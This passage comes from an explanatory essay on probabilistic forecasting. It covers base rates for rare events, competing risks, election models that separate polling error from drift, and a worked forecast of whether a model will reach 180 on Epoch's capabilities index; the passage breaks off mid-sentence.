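The chance of a new leader depends heavily on whether the question is about models or companies. By Epoch's scores, the leading models after GPT-5 were GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. All except Gemini 3 Pro came from OpenAI, so the leading company changed only twice in almost eleven months. At that rate, the chance of a new leading company within a month is about 17%, although two changes are a small basis for any estimate.

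The leader can also change without a new model release, because Epoch sometimes refits the index. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In Epoch's later scores, GPT-5.5 Pro led again, 161.3 to 161.0.

### Events that have never happened

A rate is harder to estimate when the record contains no events to count. The usual starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S successes in N trials. With no successes, this is 1/(N + 2). In an example from Steinhardt's *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a person was late to their first two meetings with him, so the rule gives a 25% chance that they will be on time for the third.

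Mann applies the rule in *Classification and Method Selection* to the chance that another country or organisation permanently disables a satellite belonging to the United States or an ally. He counts 30 years since 1995 without a confirmed case, which gives a chance of 1/32, or 3.1%, for the next year. A reader repeated the calculation and got 3.26% by counting in months and 2.21% by counting in decades.

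Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show how the rule's forecast depends on the length of a trial, using an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. A colleague who treats it as ten one-year trials gets 11/21, or 52%. Laplace's rule assumes that, before any data, every probability of an earthquake per trial is equally likely. Before looking at any data, the first seismologist therefore gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it 1/11.

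Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to treat time as continuous. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is

P(none) = (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1).

If the observation period starts with the first known event, that event should not count as evidence, and the exponent becomes −S. The satellite estimate is then 1 − (1 + 1/30)^−1 = 3.2% in any unit of time. The period for Epoch's leaders starts with Claude 3 Opus, so their estimate is 1 − (1 + 1/28)^−17 = 45%. This is almost the same as the estimate from the simple count, because the starting assumption has little effect on the result when there are 17 events.

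The formula averages over all the hazards that could have produced the record, so it accounts for both effects of time that passes without the event. That time shortens the remaining window, and it is also evidence that the hazard was lower than it seemed.

This makes the rule a poor guide to most benchmark thresholds. If CodeTest is ten months old and no system has reached 80%, the formula gives 1 − (1 + 2/10)^−1 = 17% for the next two months. The answer is the same whether the best score is 78% and rising or has been stuck at 12%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait. When the score is rising, the rule is too conservative, because it lowers the forecast every month while the threshold gets closer. The rule suits events that give no visible sign of approaching, such as a maintainer taking a leaderboard offline for the first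 time.

### When the static answer is Yes

On 3 November 2021, Steinhardt asked for the probability that Joe Biden would be president of the United States on 1 November 2024. Biden already held the office, so the static estimate, which assumes nothing changes, was practically 100%. The only risk was that he would leave office before that date.

Steinhardt tried three base rates for whether Biden would finish his term. The first was the share of terms that presidents had completed, which was 49 of 58, or 84%. The second excluded the five unfinished terms that had ended within 288 days, because Biden had already served that long. That raised the figure to 49 of 53, or 92%. The third came from actuarial tables, in which the death rate for a 78-year-old man is about 5.1% a year. At that rate, Biden had an 85% chance of surviving the term.

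The increase from 84% to 92% comes from time passing, as with the peace talks, but it is larger than a constant hazard would produce. With about 80% of the term left, a constant hazard would have raised 84% only to about 87%. More than half of the early departures came in the first fifth of the term, so the hazard had historically fallen as the term went on. But the risk of death for a president of Biden's age was rising, which is a reason to distrust the 92%.

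Steinhardt then estimated each cause separately:

| Cause | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Natural death | 10.5% | The actuarial 15%, reduced because wealthy people live longer |
| Assassination | 3.5% | Between 4 in 58 for all terms and 1.7% for the rest of a term |
| Resignation, removal, or the end of the presidency | 2% | One resignation in 58 terms, plus a small allowance |
| Total | 16% | |

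This gives an 84% chance that Biden would still be president. Adding the probabilities of the causes slightly overstates the risk, because a president can leave only once. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each cause gives 0.895 × 0.965 × 0.98 = 85%. The calculation accounts for Biden's age, but it also required several judgement calls, which Steinhardt warns let in personal bias. The prediction market PredictIt gave a 22% chance that Biden would resign before the end of his term, and Steinhardt found the difference confusing.

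Biden was still president on 1 November 2024. This was the likely outcome under all of these estimates, so it does little to show which was best.

### Competing risks

Any of the causes would have meant No in Biden's case, so it didn't matter which came first. A benchmark question can involve competing risks, where whichever event happens first decides the outcome. For example, a system may reach 80% on CodeTest, or the maintainers may first revise the tasks or retire the benchmark.

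Let a be the hazard of a system reaching the milestone and b the hazard of a revision or retirement. Neither has happened by time t with probability exp(−(a + b)t). The chance that the milestone then comes first in a short interval dt is that probability times a dt. Adding up these chances from now until T gives

P(reached first by T) = a/(a + b) × (1 − exp(−(a + b)T)).

The right-hand part is the chance that either event happens in time, and a/(a + b) is the fraction of that chance in which the milestone comes first. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.4 a year, with one year to go, the chance that something happens is 1 − exp(−1.2) = 70%. The milestone comes first in two-thirds of those cases, so there is a 47% chance that a system reaches it first and a 23% chance that a revision or retirement comes first. The remaining 30% is the chance that neither happens. Both hazards are invented for this example,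 and a real value for b would have to come from the history of the benchmark and others like it.

If the forecaster ignored revisions, the chance would be 1 − exp(−0.8) = 55%. A common correction multiplies this by the chance of no revision all year, exp(−0.4) = 67%, and gets 37%. That is too low because it also excludes cases in which a revision comes after the milestone, when a by-date question may already have resolved Yes.

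The right forecast also depends on what a revision does to the question:

| If a revision comes first | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The question resolves No | 47% |
| The question continues on the original tasks, with the same hazard | 55% |
| The question is annulled | 61% |

The last figure, 0.466/(0.466 + 0.301), is the chance of Yes if the question is not annulled. It is the right one to state because annulled questions are not scored.

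Some questions have no deadline and are only about which event comes first. With constant hazards, the chance that a system reaches 80% before a revision or retirement is a/(a + b) = 67%, and it stays at 67% as long as neither happens. If the hazards change at different rates, the forecast can move in either direction over time. The hazards may also be linked. A strong new model makes the milestone more likely, but the maintainers may replace the tasks because of its high score. In that case, raising a for an expected release without raising b would make the forecast too high.

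### Paying too little attention to the deadline

People often give nearly the same probability for a short window as for a long one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied a similar tendency, called scope insensitivity, in which people respond about equally to the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. He predicted that forecasters would treat deadlines the same way. If asked how likely an event was within three months, they would weigh the arguments for and against it and ignore the time limit.

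Barbara Mellers, who studied forecasting with Tetlock, tested this in 2012 with questions about the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. Some forecasters estimated the chance that it would fall within three months and others the chance that it would fall within six, so no forecaster could compare the two. The constant-hazard column shows the six-month forecast that each three-month forecast implies.

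| Group | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | 6 months at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

Superforecasters, the people with the best records in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, gave answers close to what a constant hazard implies, while regular forecasters' answers left almost no chance that Assad would fall in the second three months. The Syrian question was an extreme case. On the other questions in these studies, regular forecasters paid some attention to the window, but too little. In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock compares this error to another, in which people judge a detailed story about a flood more likely than a flood of any kind.

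Language models have made the cruder mistake of giving forecasts that contradict each other. An event can't be less likely to happen by December than by June, because anything that happens by June has also happened by December. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applied a similar test to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two models from 2023. Their forecasts of sporting records sometimes got worse from one year to the next, which is impossible for a record. Such a test can expose an error before the outcome is known, but it can't show which of the two forecasts is wrong.

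Paleka and colleagues connect this kind of test to scope insensitivity, but passing it is not enough, since the regular forecasters' 40% and 41% would pass. A stricter check converts a set of forecasts into hazards. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 30% chance within three months, 35% within six and 36% within a year. The implied monthly hazard is −ln(0.70)/3 = 0.119 for the first three months, −ln(0.65/0.70)/3 = 0.025 for the next three, and −ln(0.64/0.65)/6 = 0.003 for the last six. A fall of that size might make sense if the only relevant release were due within three months. If companies will keep releasing models all year, the forecast for the longest window is almost certainly too low.

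## How election forecasters separate polling error from later change

A measurement can be wrong when it is published, and the quantity it measures can change before the deadline. Election forecasters, who answer snapshot questions, have to allow for both, and they can use decades of polls and results to estimate how large each effect is.

### From a nowcast to a forecast

In *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024), Andrew Gelman, who has helped build The Economist's election models, distinguishes the polls today, the polls just before the election, and the result. Voters can change their minds during the campaign, which is drift, and even the last polls can miss the result, which is polling error. Anyone who reads today's poll average as a forecast assumes no drift and no polling error.

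A nowcast is the probability that a candidate would win if people voted today. It allows for polling error but not for drift, while a forecast allows for both. If the two are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = polling-error variance + drift variance.

Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points, polling error has a standard deviation of 4 points, and drift has one of 3 points. Write Φ(x) for the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below x standard deviations above its mean. Then

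nowcast: Φ(3/4) = 77%;

forecast: Φ(3/√(4² + 3²)) = Φ(3/5) = 73%.

Adding the standard deviations directly would give 7 points instead of 5 and a forecast of 67%, which is too cautious because the two errors will often partly cancel. Squaring the standard deviations before adding them also gives the larger source of error a disproportionate effect on the total, as the table shows for the same 3-point lead.

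| Polling error | Drift | Total | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | none | 4.0 points | 77% |
| 4 points | 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 76% |
| 4 points | 3 points | 5.0 points | 73% |
| 4 points | 10 points | 10.8 points | 61% |
| 2 points | 3 points | 3.6 points | 80% |

Halving the drift adds three percentage points to the forecast, and halving the polling error adds seven. If the two errors tend to go in the same direction, the forecaster must also add twice their covariance to the sum of their variances. If the polls are more likely to move one way than the other, the forecaster should change the expected lead as well as the spread.

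In a close race, small changes in the expected vote share or its standard deviation make a large difference to a candidate's chance of winning. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, assume that Joe Biden needed 51.7% of the two-party vote to win the electoral college, the state-by-state count that decides US presidential elections. With an expected share of 54% and a standard deviation of 2 points, his chance of winning was 87.5%. Lowering the expected share by half a point reduces that to about 82%, and raising the standard deviation to 3 points instead reduces it to about 78%. Nobody can measure public opinion that precisely, so Gelman and colleagues see no value in reporting a forecast to a tenth of a percentage point.

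A 50% forecast doesn't mean the result will be close. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2024 expected a fairly large polling error at least half of the time. If the expected lead is zero and the total standard deviation is 5 points, the winner's margin has only a 16% chance of being under one point and a 32% chance of being over five.

### The polling error that averaging cannot remove

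Pollsters usually publish a margin of error that covers only random sampling error. For a survey of 800 people, the 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 1.8 points.

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The root mean square error, an average that gives large misses extra weight, was about 3.5 points, or twice what the stated margins imply. It was 2.5 points for presidential polls, 3.7 for Senate polls and 3.9 for polls for governor. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 88% of presidential polls and 73% of Senate polls.

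Part of this error is common to every poll of the same election. Pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so their polls tend to miss in the same direction. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated that this shared error averages about 2 points in size. It favoured neither party over the whole period, so a forecaster could not have corrected for it in advance.

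If the shared error is normally distributed, an average size of 2 points means a standard deviation of about 2.5. The part that differs from poll to poll must then be about 2.45 points to give a total of 3.5, and the typical error of an average of n polls is

√(2.5² + 2.45²/n).

Averaging ten polls reduces the error from 3.5 points to 2.6, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 2.5. If the polls' errors were independent, a hundred polls would reduce it to 0.35. These figures are for one candidate's share of the two-party vote. The error in the lead is twice as large, because every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses.

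Measuring polling error requires an assumption about how opinion changed after each poll, since a poll from three weeks before the election can differ from the result because voters changed their minds. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues allowed for a steady trend in each race. They also found, in 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of campaigns, that polls from a month before the election were almost as accurate as polls from the last week.

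Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, object that opinion doesn't always move in a straight line, and that any bend in the trend then counts as polling error. They let opinion follow a random walk, in which each day's support equals the previous day's plus a small random step. For a large poll taken t days before the election, the gap between poll and result then has an average of α, the shared polling error, and a variance of

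τ² + tγ²,

where τ is the extra noise in a single poll and γ is the daily drift. If γ is 0.3 points, drift has a standard deviation of 1.4 points over three weeks and 3 points over 100 days. Old polls therefore say less about polling error than recent ones.

In Florida in 2016, for example, voters moved towards Donald Trump late in the campaign, and the last polls were fairly accurate. The straight-line method's estimate of a bias towards Hillary Clinton became more certain as it included older polls, while the random-walk method's did not. Across all races, Tierney and Volfovsky conclude that earlier estimates of the shared error were about 10% too extreme for presidential elections and 25% too extreme for the Senate. Most of the shared error remains after this correction. They still find that polls overstated support for the Democrats by about 2 points in both 2016 and 2020.

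### The Economist's 2020 model

*An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes a forecast that handles polling error separately from drift in opinion. The model extends the method in Drew Linzer's *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (2013), which starts from a historical forecast and updates it with state polls.

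The calculation starts with a prior for election day, which is the model's estimate before it takes in any polls. This prior comes from a regression on past elections that predicts each state's vote from what forecasters call the fundamentals: the economy, the president's approval rating and whether the president is running again. For the economy, Morris (2020), in *Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting*, lists an index of eight measures of growth.

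From there, the model runs a random walk backwards to the present. The size of the daily steps determines how much drift the model allows, and Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris chose the step size by testing the model on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections and the first months of 2020. The steps are correlated between states, more strongly between similar ones, so a gain for Biden in one Midwestern state also raises his estimate in neighbouring states.

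The polls then enter as noisy readings of opinion on the days when people answered them. The published version, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election*, gives the share that a state poll should show as

logit(share) = μ + α + ζ + ξ,

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) keeps the share between 0% and 100%. Here μ is actual opinion in that state on that day. The term α corrects for known features of the poll, such as the company, whether it used the telephone or the internet, and whether it adjusted for party. The term ζ is an extra error for that one poll, and ξ is an error that all polls in the state share. The shared errors are also correlated between states, so the model allows for the polls being wrong across a whole region at once.

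In a simplified example with invented numbers, the fundamentals give a prior of 53% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the polls show 51% with a standard deviation of 2 points for polling error. With 100 days left, possible drift in opinion adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the polls have a variance of 4 + 9 = 13, against 9 for the prior. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives the polls 9/(9 + 13) = 41% of the weight and produces a forecast of 52.2%. If the polls still show 51% on election day, no drift remains and their variance is 4, so their weight rises to 69% and the forecast falls to 51.6%.

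Those weights follow from the assumed sizes of the errors, so a forecaster who allows for more drift automatically relies less on the polls. Gelman's team checked this by adding 4 points to Biden's share in every Pennsylvania poll. The model's estimate for Pennsylvania rose by about 3 points, because it attributed the rest to a possible error shared by all of the state's polls.

### Overconfidence in the tails

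In October 2020, the model gave Biden a 95% chance of winning the electoral college and a more than 99% chance of winning the popular vote. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, Gelman wondered whether these numbers were too close to 100%. The model's 95% interval for Biden's vote share ran from 51.5% to 57.5%, so a tie was about three standard deviations below the midpoint.

How unlikely that is depends on the shape of the error distribution. Biden would stay above 50% with a probability of 99.9% if errors were normal, and 98% if they followed a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which makes large errors more common. His chance of losing the popular vote is therefore about 15 times as high under the t distribution. The full model has many sources of error, so changing their shape would have had a smaller effect on its forecast.

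The team had compared the normal and t distributions a few months earlier and kept the normal because the choice made little difference. Biden's chance of winning was then about 85%, and in a simple calculation, switching to the t distribution lowers a chance of that size by only about three percentage points. Gelman writes that the team could have foreseen the problem by simulating a few more months of stable polls. Biden won about 52.3% of the two-party vote, inside the interval but near its lower end.

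Neither shape covers events outside the model, which forecasts how people intend to vote and so has no term for uncounted ballots or the death of a candidate. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) reports that The Economist's team allowed for more polling error for 2024 than for 2020.

### The dispute over drift in 2024

In mid-July 2024, FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 54% chance of being re-elected, while The Economist gave Trump a 75% chance of winning. Their poll averages were nearly the same, with the Republicans at 51.6% of the two-party vote in one and 51.3% in the other.

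Nate Silver had founded FiveThirtyEight and later left with the rights to his old model. The site then hired G. Elliott Morris, who had worked on The Economist's 2020 model, to build a new one. Silver, in *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, complains that it allowed for far too much drift because it relied on polls going back to 1948. American voters are now so polarised, he argues, that few of them change sides during a campaign. He thinks polling error can still be large, as it was in 2020. (Silver sells a competing forecast and says openly that he is not a fan of Morris.)

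He also suspects that FiveThirtyEight mistook polling error for drift. Its estimates came from state polls, and many states have only a few polls a month. If two readings each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the true drift between them has a standard deviation of 3 points, their difference has a standard deviation of √(9 + 4 + 4) = 4.1 points. A forecaster who treats all 4.1 points as drift and then adds polling error counts some of the polling error twice.

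Two numbers from Silver's article allow a rough estimate of how far apart the models were. His own forecast had Biden losing the popular vote by 0.6 points, with a 1.4% chance of winning it by ten points or more. FiveThirtyEight had Biden winning by 2.6 points, with a 14% chance of a double-digit win. If both distributions are normal, the total standard deviations are

Silver: (10 + 0.6)/2.20 = 4.8 points;

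FiveThirtyEight: (10 − 2.6)/1.08 = 6.9 points.

If both models had a polling error of 4 points, the remaining error, from drift, would be 2.7 points for Silver and 5.6 for FiveThirtyEight, about twice as much.

Large swings in opinion have happened before. Jimmy Carter was once 30 points ahead in 1976 and barely won, and Michael Dukakis lost decisively in 1988 after leading in the polls. In *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*, Gelman identifies the central question as whether a swing like that of 1988 was still possible in 2024, without saying that either side was right. A forecast that allows for only small swings is more informative, but it fails badly if a large one occurs.

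Gelman also noticed that FiveThirtyEight had been the more cautious forecaster in 2020, when Silver ran it. Its 95% interval for Florida that August ran from Biden winning by 18 points to Trump winning by 14. The Economist's interval, from a model that Morris had helped to build, was narrower, from Biden by 16 to Trump by 6. Both men had since changed employers and changed how much uncertainty they allowed for. Gelman tentatively suggests that a forecaster's institution may influence how much uncertainty he allows for.

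Besides drift, the two forecasts differed in how much weight they gave the fundamentals. Silver estimated that FiveThirtyEight gave them about 85%, while he gave them 30%. Biden left the race on 21 July, so no election tested the two forecasts.

### Whether polls wander or return

If a candidate's lead follows a random walk and jumps from 3 points to 7, the best guess for election day is 7, with more uncertainty the further away the election is. But a jump after a party convention or a debate often fades. Polls that tend to return to a usual level are called mean-reverting.

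Sam Wang, a neuroscientist at Princeton, built his forecasts on this idea. FiveThirtyEight's long-range forecast used the economy to predict where the polls would settle. Wang argues in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Why is the PEC polls-only forecast so stable?* that polls alone are enough, because past campaigns show how far polls can move in an election year. He uses those campaigns to estimate where the current polls will drift.

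To see how much this matters, suppose random events move the lead by a standard deviation of 2 points a month, and the election is four months away. In a random walk, drift has a standard deviation of 4 points by election day. If the lead also loses half of its distance from the usual level each month, the standard deviation levels off at 2.3 points. With a polling error of 4 points and a usual lead of 3, the forecasts are:

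| Lead today | Random walk | Mean reversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points (the usual level) | 70% | 74% |
| 7 points (after a jump) | 89% | 76% |

Mean reversion makes the forecast more confident when the lead is normal and less confident after a jump. It also keeps the forecast steady, since a 4-point jump in the lead adds only 2 percentage points to the forecast.

Gelman and colleagues also think that polls tend to return to a usual level more than they drift, but that this level is unknown and can change. Someone who estimates it from this year's polls may mistake a lasting change in opinion for a temporary one. The Economist's model includes some reversion because its fundamentals-based prior pulls the election-day estimate back.

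Trump's win in 2016, sometimes taken as a test of Wang's approach, is strong evidence that his site allowed too little for shared polling error, but it gives almost no evidence about whether polls revert. On election day, Wang's site gave Clinton more than a 99% chance and FiveThirtyEight gave her 70%, according to *Unskewing the Election* (2016). Almost no time was left for drift of any kind, and Wang's site gave more than 99% under its "random drift" measure too, so the disagreement was about polling error. For a 3-point lead, a 99% forecast requires a total standard deviation of 1.3 points, and a 70% forecast requires 5.7. Wang later put the shared error that year at about 1.5 points, in the Princeton Election Consortium's *A final snapshot and House prediction*.

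### When a forecast moves too much

A poll average can move in a predictable direction, as it did in the summer of 1988, when an informed observer could have expected George H. W. Bush to gain on Dukakis. A good forecast should already have included that gain. If g(s) is the forecast on day s, then for any later day t,

E[g(t) | everything known on day s] = g(s).

A quantity with this property is called a martingale. The property means that forecasters should not be able to predict which way their own forecast will move next. The forecast for the Putin–Zelenskyy meeting had this property. In 2024, Slate overlooked it in publishing a prediction that FiveThirtyEight's forecast would turn against Biden as the election approached. Gelman replied that this would follow only if the polls stayed where they were.

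The condition also limits how much a forecast should move in total. Successive changes are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the final outcome:

expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p),

where p is the first forecast. Starting from 84%, the sum should average 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134 over the campaign. A fall to 52% and a recovery to 84% would use up 2 × 0.32² = 0.205.

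Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, and Dhruv Madeka, who worked on Bloomberg's 2016 forecast, argued that FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast moved too much in that way. They compare a forecast to the price of an option that pays a fixed sum if a candidate wins. The more the polls can still move, the closer the price should be to one half, and the less it should react to each new poll. In the example of the 3-point lead, raising the drift from 3 points to 10 lowers the forecast from 73% to 61%. If news can easily push a candidate from 84% to 52% and back, 84% was too confident. Someone who paid 20 cents for a contract worth $1 if Trump won, then sold it for 40 cents, would make 20 cents whoever won.

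That profit is safe only if the trader can tell in advance that the price will rise. Large movements alone don't violate the condition, because even a perfect forecaster will sometimes face an eventful campaign. If a martingale moves in small steps, a forecast of 84% has a one in three chance (0.16/0.48) of falling to 52% at some point. From there, it has a 62% chance (0.52/0.84) of returning to 84%. The full swing should therefore happen in about one in five campaigns that start at 84%. Repeated swings, or the same pattern in several elections, would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

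When Madeka questioned The Economist's confidence in June 2020, Morris found the criticism pedantic. He answered that election polls don't behave like a free random walk, because the economy, approval ratings and polarisation limit where they can end up. Those limits are a good reason for a forecast far from 50% in June, if the forecaster is right about them. Gelman agreed with Madeka that wild swings should be rare, though not impossible.

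Gelman, Morris and colleagues later accepted that neither forecast met the martingale condition. FiveThirtyEight's 2020 method was a series of adjustments with no single probability model behind it. The Economist's model treated the latest economic figures and approval ratings as if they would stay the same until November. Gelman and colleagues expect that a version that also forecast those figures would have been less confident of a Biden win in the early months.

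## Applying the election method to a benchmark threshold

Each part of an election forecast has a counterpart in a benchmark question, although some of the counterparts fit badly.

| Election forecast | Benchmark forecast | What researchers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | Evaluation results | Score tables |
| Shared polling error | Effects of a common scoring rule or harness | Comparisons of single models under different harnesses |
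| Drift in opinion | New models | Release dates and scores |
| Fundamentals | Long-run capability trend | Fitted trend lines with prediction intervals |
| Election day | Deadline | The text of each question |

The first two columns are paired by analogy, not by an established method. The worked forecast below takes its scores and trend from Epoch AI, but the threshold, spread and weights are illustrative choices.

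### Where the analogy fails

An election's vote count shows how wrong the polls were, but a benchmark deadline brings only another evaluation result, usually from the same tasks and harness. If the CodeTest harness lowers every model's score by five points today, it will probably do the same in December, and someone forecasting the leaderboard can ignore the loss. A shared error matters when the forecaster's score and the resolution source use different methods, and it can then be very large. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real programming problems. With a simple harness, the model solved about 33% of them, while the best public entry using the same model had solved 62.2%.

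Opinion can drift towards either candidate, so election forecasters worry mostly about how far it might move. A benchmark's record score can only rise, barring a revision, and on most AI benchmarks it rises quickly. The record on Epoch's index has typically gained about seven points in six months, with a standard deviation of two or three, so leaving out the expected rise would cause a larger error than misjudging the spread.

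The rise also comes in jumps, when companies release new models. In Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, the record rose 12 times after o1-mini set it in September 2024, by 0.3 to 6.0 points each time. A smooth random walk is a fair approximation for a window with several releases, but the release-by-release calculation works better for a window with one or none.

Percentage scores also have a ceiling. A model that moves from 76% to 80% on CodeTest has cut its failures by a sixth, while one that moves from 95% to 99% has cut them by four-fifths. Log-odds, the logit scale of The Economist's election model, reflect this difference. The first move is 0.23 on that scale and the second is 1.65, about seven times as far. A forecaster can apply the trend and the spread in log-odds and then convert the answer back into a percentage. (Flawed tasks may hold the real ceiling lower.)

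Epoch's index already uses this scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the log-odds of a model's expected score on a benchmark are

α × (C − D),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the rate at which the score responds to ability. Epoch estimates all three from the benchmark results, and C is the number it publishes as the index. It fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model starts at 50% on both, a gain of 14 index points takes it to 75% on WeirdML and 95% on ARC-AGI. Another 14 points would add less than five percentage points on ARC-AGI.

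### Touching a threshold and ending above it

Suppose a rating is 5 points below a threshold and moves randomly without a trend, and its change by the deadline has a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance that it ends above the threshold is 1 − Φ(1) = 16%. The chance that it touches the threshold before the deadline is exactly twice as high, 32%, because a rating that reaches the threshold is then as likely to finish below it as above it.

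With a trend, the two halves are no longer equal. Let g be the gap to the threshold, m the expected change by the deadline and s the standard deviation of that change. Then

P(ends above) = Φ((m − g)/s);

P(touches) = Φ((m − g)/s) + exp(2mg/s²) × Φ(−(m + g)/s).

With no trend, m is zero, so the two terms in the second formula are equal. In the table, the gap and the standard deviation both stay at 5 points.

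| Expected change | Ends above | Touches |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 5% | 16% |
| 0 | 16% | 32% |
| +3 points | 34% | 53% |
| +5 points | 50% | 67% |

The formulas assume that the rating moves continuously. A rating updated monthly has fewer chances to reach the threshold, so the true probability lies between the two columns. Simulation can account for such details. For questions about a quantity with past data, the forecasting bot in *Classification and Method Selection* estimates the trend, the volatility and any tendency to return to a usual level. It then simulates many paths to the deadline and counts how many cross the threshold. The method suits a stable process with a long record, which few AI benchmarks have.

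A best-ever score cannot drop below the threshold after reaching it, so the first formula is enough if m and s describe the record itself. The second formula is for ratings that can fall, such as the Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Pimpale and colleagues note that an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, so a model can lose points without changing.

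### A forecast for Epoch's index

According to Epoch AI, single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is one reason to forecast an index that combines many of them. An example question, asked on 11 November 2026, is whether any model will score at least 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 11 May 2027. The question uses each model's score as Epoch first publishes it.

The starting point is the record score, 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set this record. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Since 174 is below the threshold, the static estimate is close to zero.

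The trend is a straight line that Epoch AI fitted, using data from 1 September, to the 13 reasoning models that led the index when they came out. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier non-reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 and found a rise of about 15 points a year since then. At 14 points a year, the record would rise by 7 points in six months, to an expected 181.

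Past windows of the same length are a natural guide to the spread. The 18 windows used here are the six-month periods that start on the first day of each month from October 2024 to March 2026. In Epoch's September table, the record's gains over these windows range from 3.2 to 11.4 points, with a mean of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 2.1.

That is probably too narrow, because the windows overlap and the whole period contains fewer than four separate half-years. The index also rose by about 12 points in the six months that ended on 11 November, more than in any of the 18 windows, though this figure compares scores from two editions of the index. As an upper guide, the standard deviation would have been 4.8 points if jumps of the past sizes had arrived at random times, at the same average rate. Companies release models more regularly than that, so 3 points is a reasonable compromise.

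The scores are uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8. Adding this uncertainty to the 3 points would count it twice, because the past gains are differences between published scores and already include the errors in those scores.

The first answer is then

P(record of at least 180) = Φ((174 + 7 − 180)/3) = Φ(0.33) = 63%.

The formula for touching a threshold would have given 71%, which is too high for a record. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

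| Change | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Starting score of 169, as before Claude Fable 5.2 | 9% |
| Trend of 16 points a year | 75% |
| Trend of 19 points a year | 88% |
| Standard deviation of 2.1 points | 68% |
| Standard deviation of 4.8 points | 58% |
| Threshold of 178 | 84% |
| Threshold of 185 | 9% |
| Deadline of 31 December 2027 | 99% |

The 19-point trend is the average rate from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2. The last row lets the standard deviation grow with the square root of time, to 4.5 points. The expected record is so close to the threshold that the probability depends much more on the starting score than on the spread. One model released two days before the forecast raised the probability from 9% to 63% by raising the starting score.

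### Whether the surplus lasts

The 63% figure is based on the assumption that progress continues at the usual rate from the new record. But Epoch's line had reached 167.9 on 9 November, so Claude Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above it. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a new leading model on that date had an upper limit of 173.9. Election forecasters similarly have to decide how much of a candidate's jump in the polls will last.

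The line reaches 175 on 11 May 2027. If all of the 6-point surplus lasts, the expected record is 181, as before. If half of it lasts, the expected record is 178 and the forecast drops to 25%. If none of it lasts, new models will score about 175 on average, and the forecast is 5%. The record would still be at least 174, but that doesn't make it more likely to reach 180.

Epoch's data give some reason to expect the surplus to shrink. The record was above the line at the start of only two of the 18 windows, and in those two it rose 4.8 and 3.2 points over the next six months, well below the average. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Epoch fitted the line to the same records, and later scores will always seem to return to a line drawn through the middle of the data.

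The surplus may also be partly an artefact. Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three points lower than in the November newsletter. Epoch changed its statistical method between the two, although Bogaart and colleagues put the average effect on stronger models at only about one point. If the current edition scores the newest models higher for any reason, a line fitted to current scores would probably be higher too, and the surplus would be smaller. A forecaster should then expect a larger share of the remaining surplus to last.

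Progress may also have sped up. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI systems' contributions to AI research could speed it up, but they describe the new score as just one data point.

With weights of 50% on the whole surplus lasting, 30% on half and 20% on none, the forecast is

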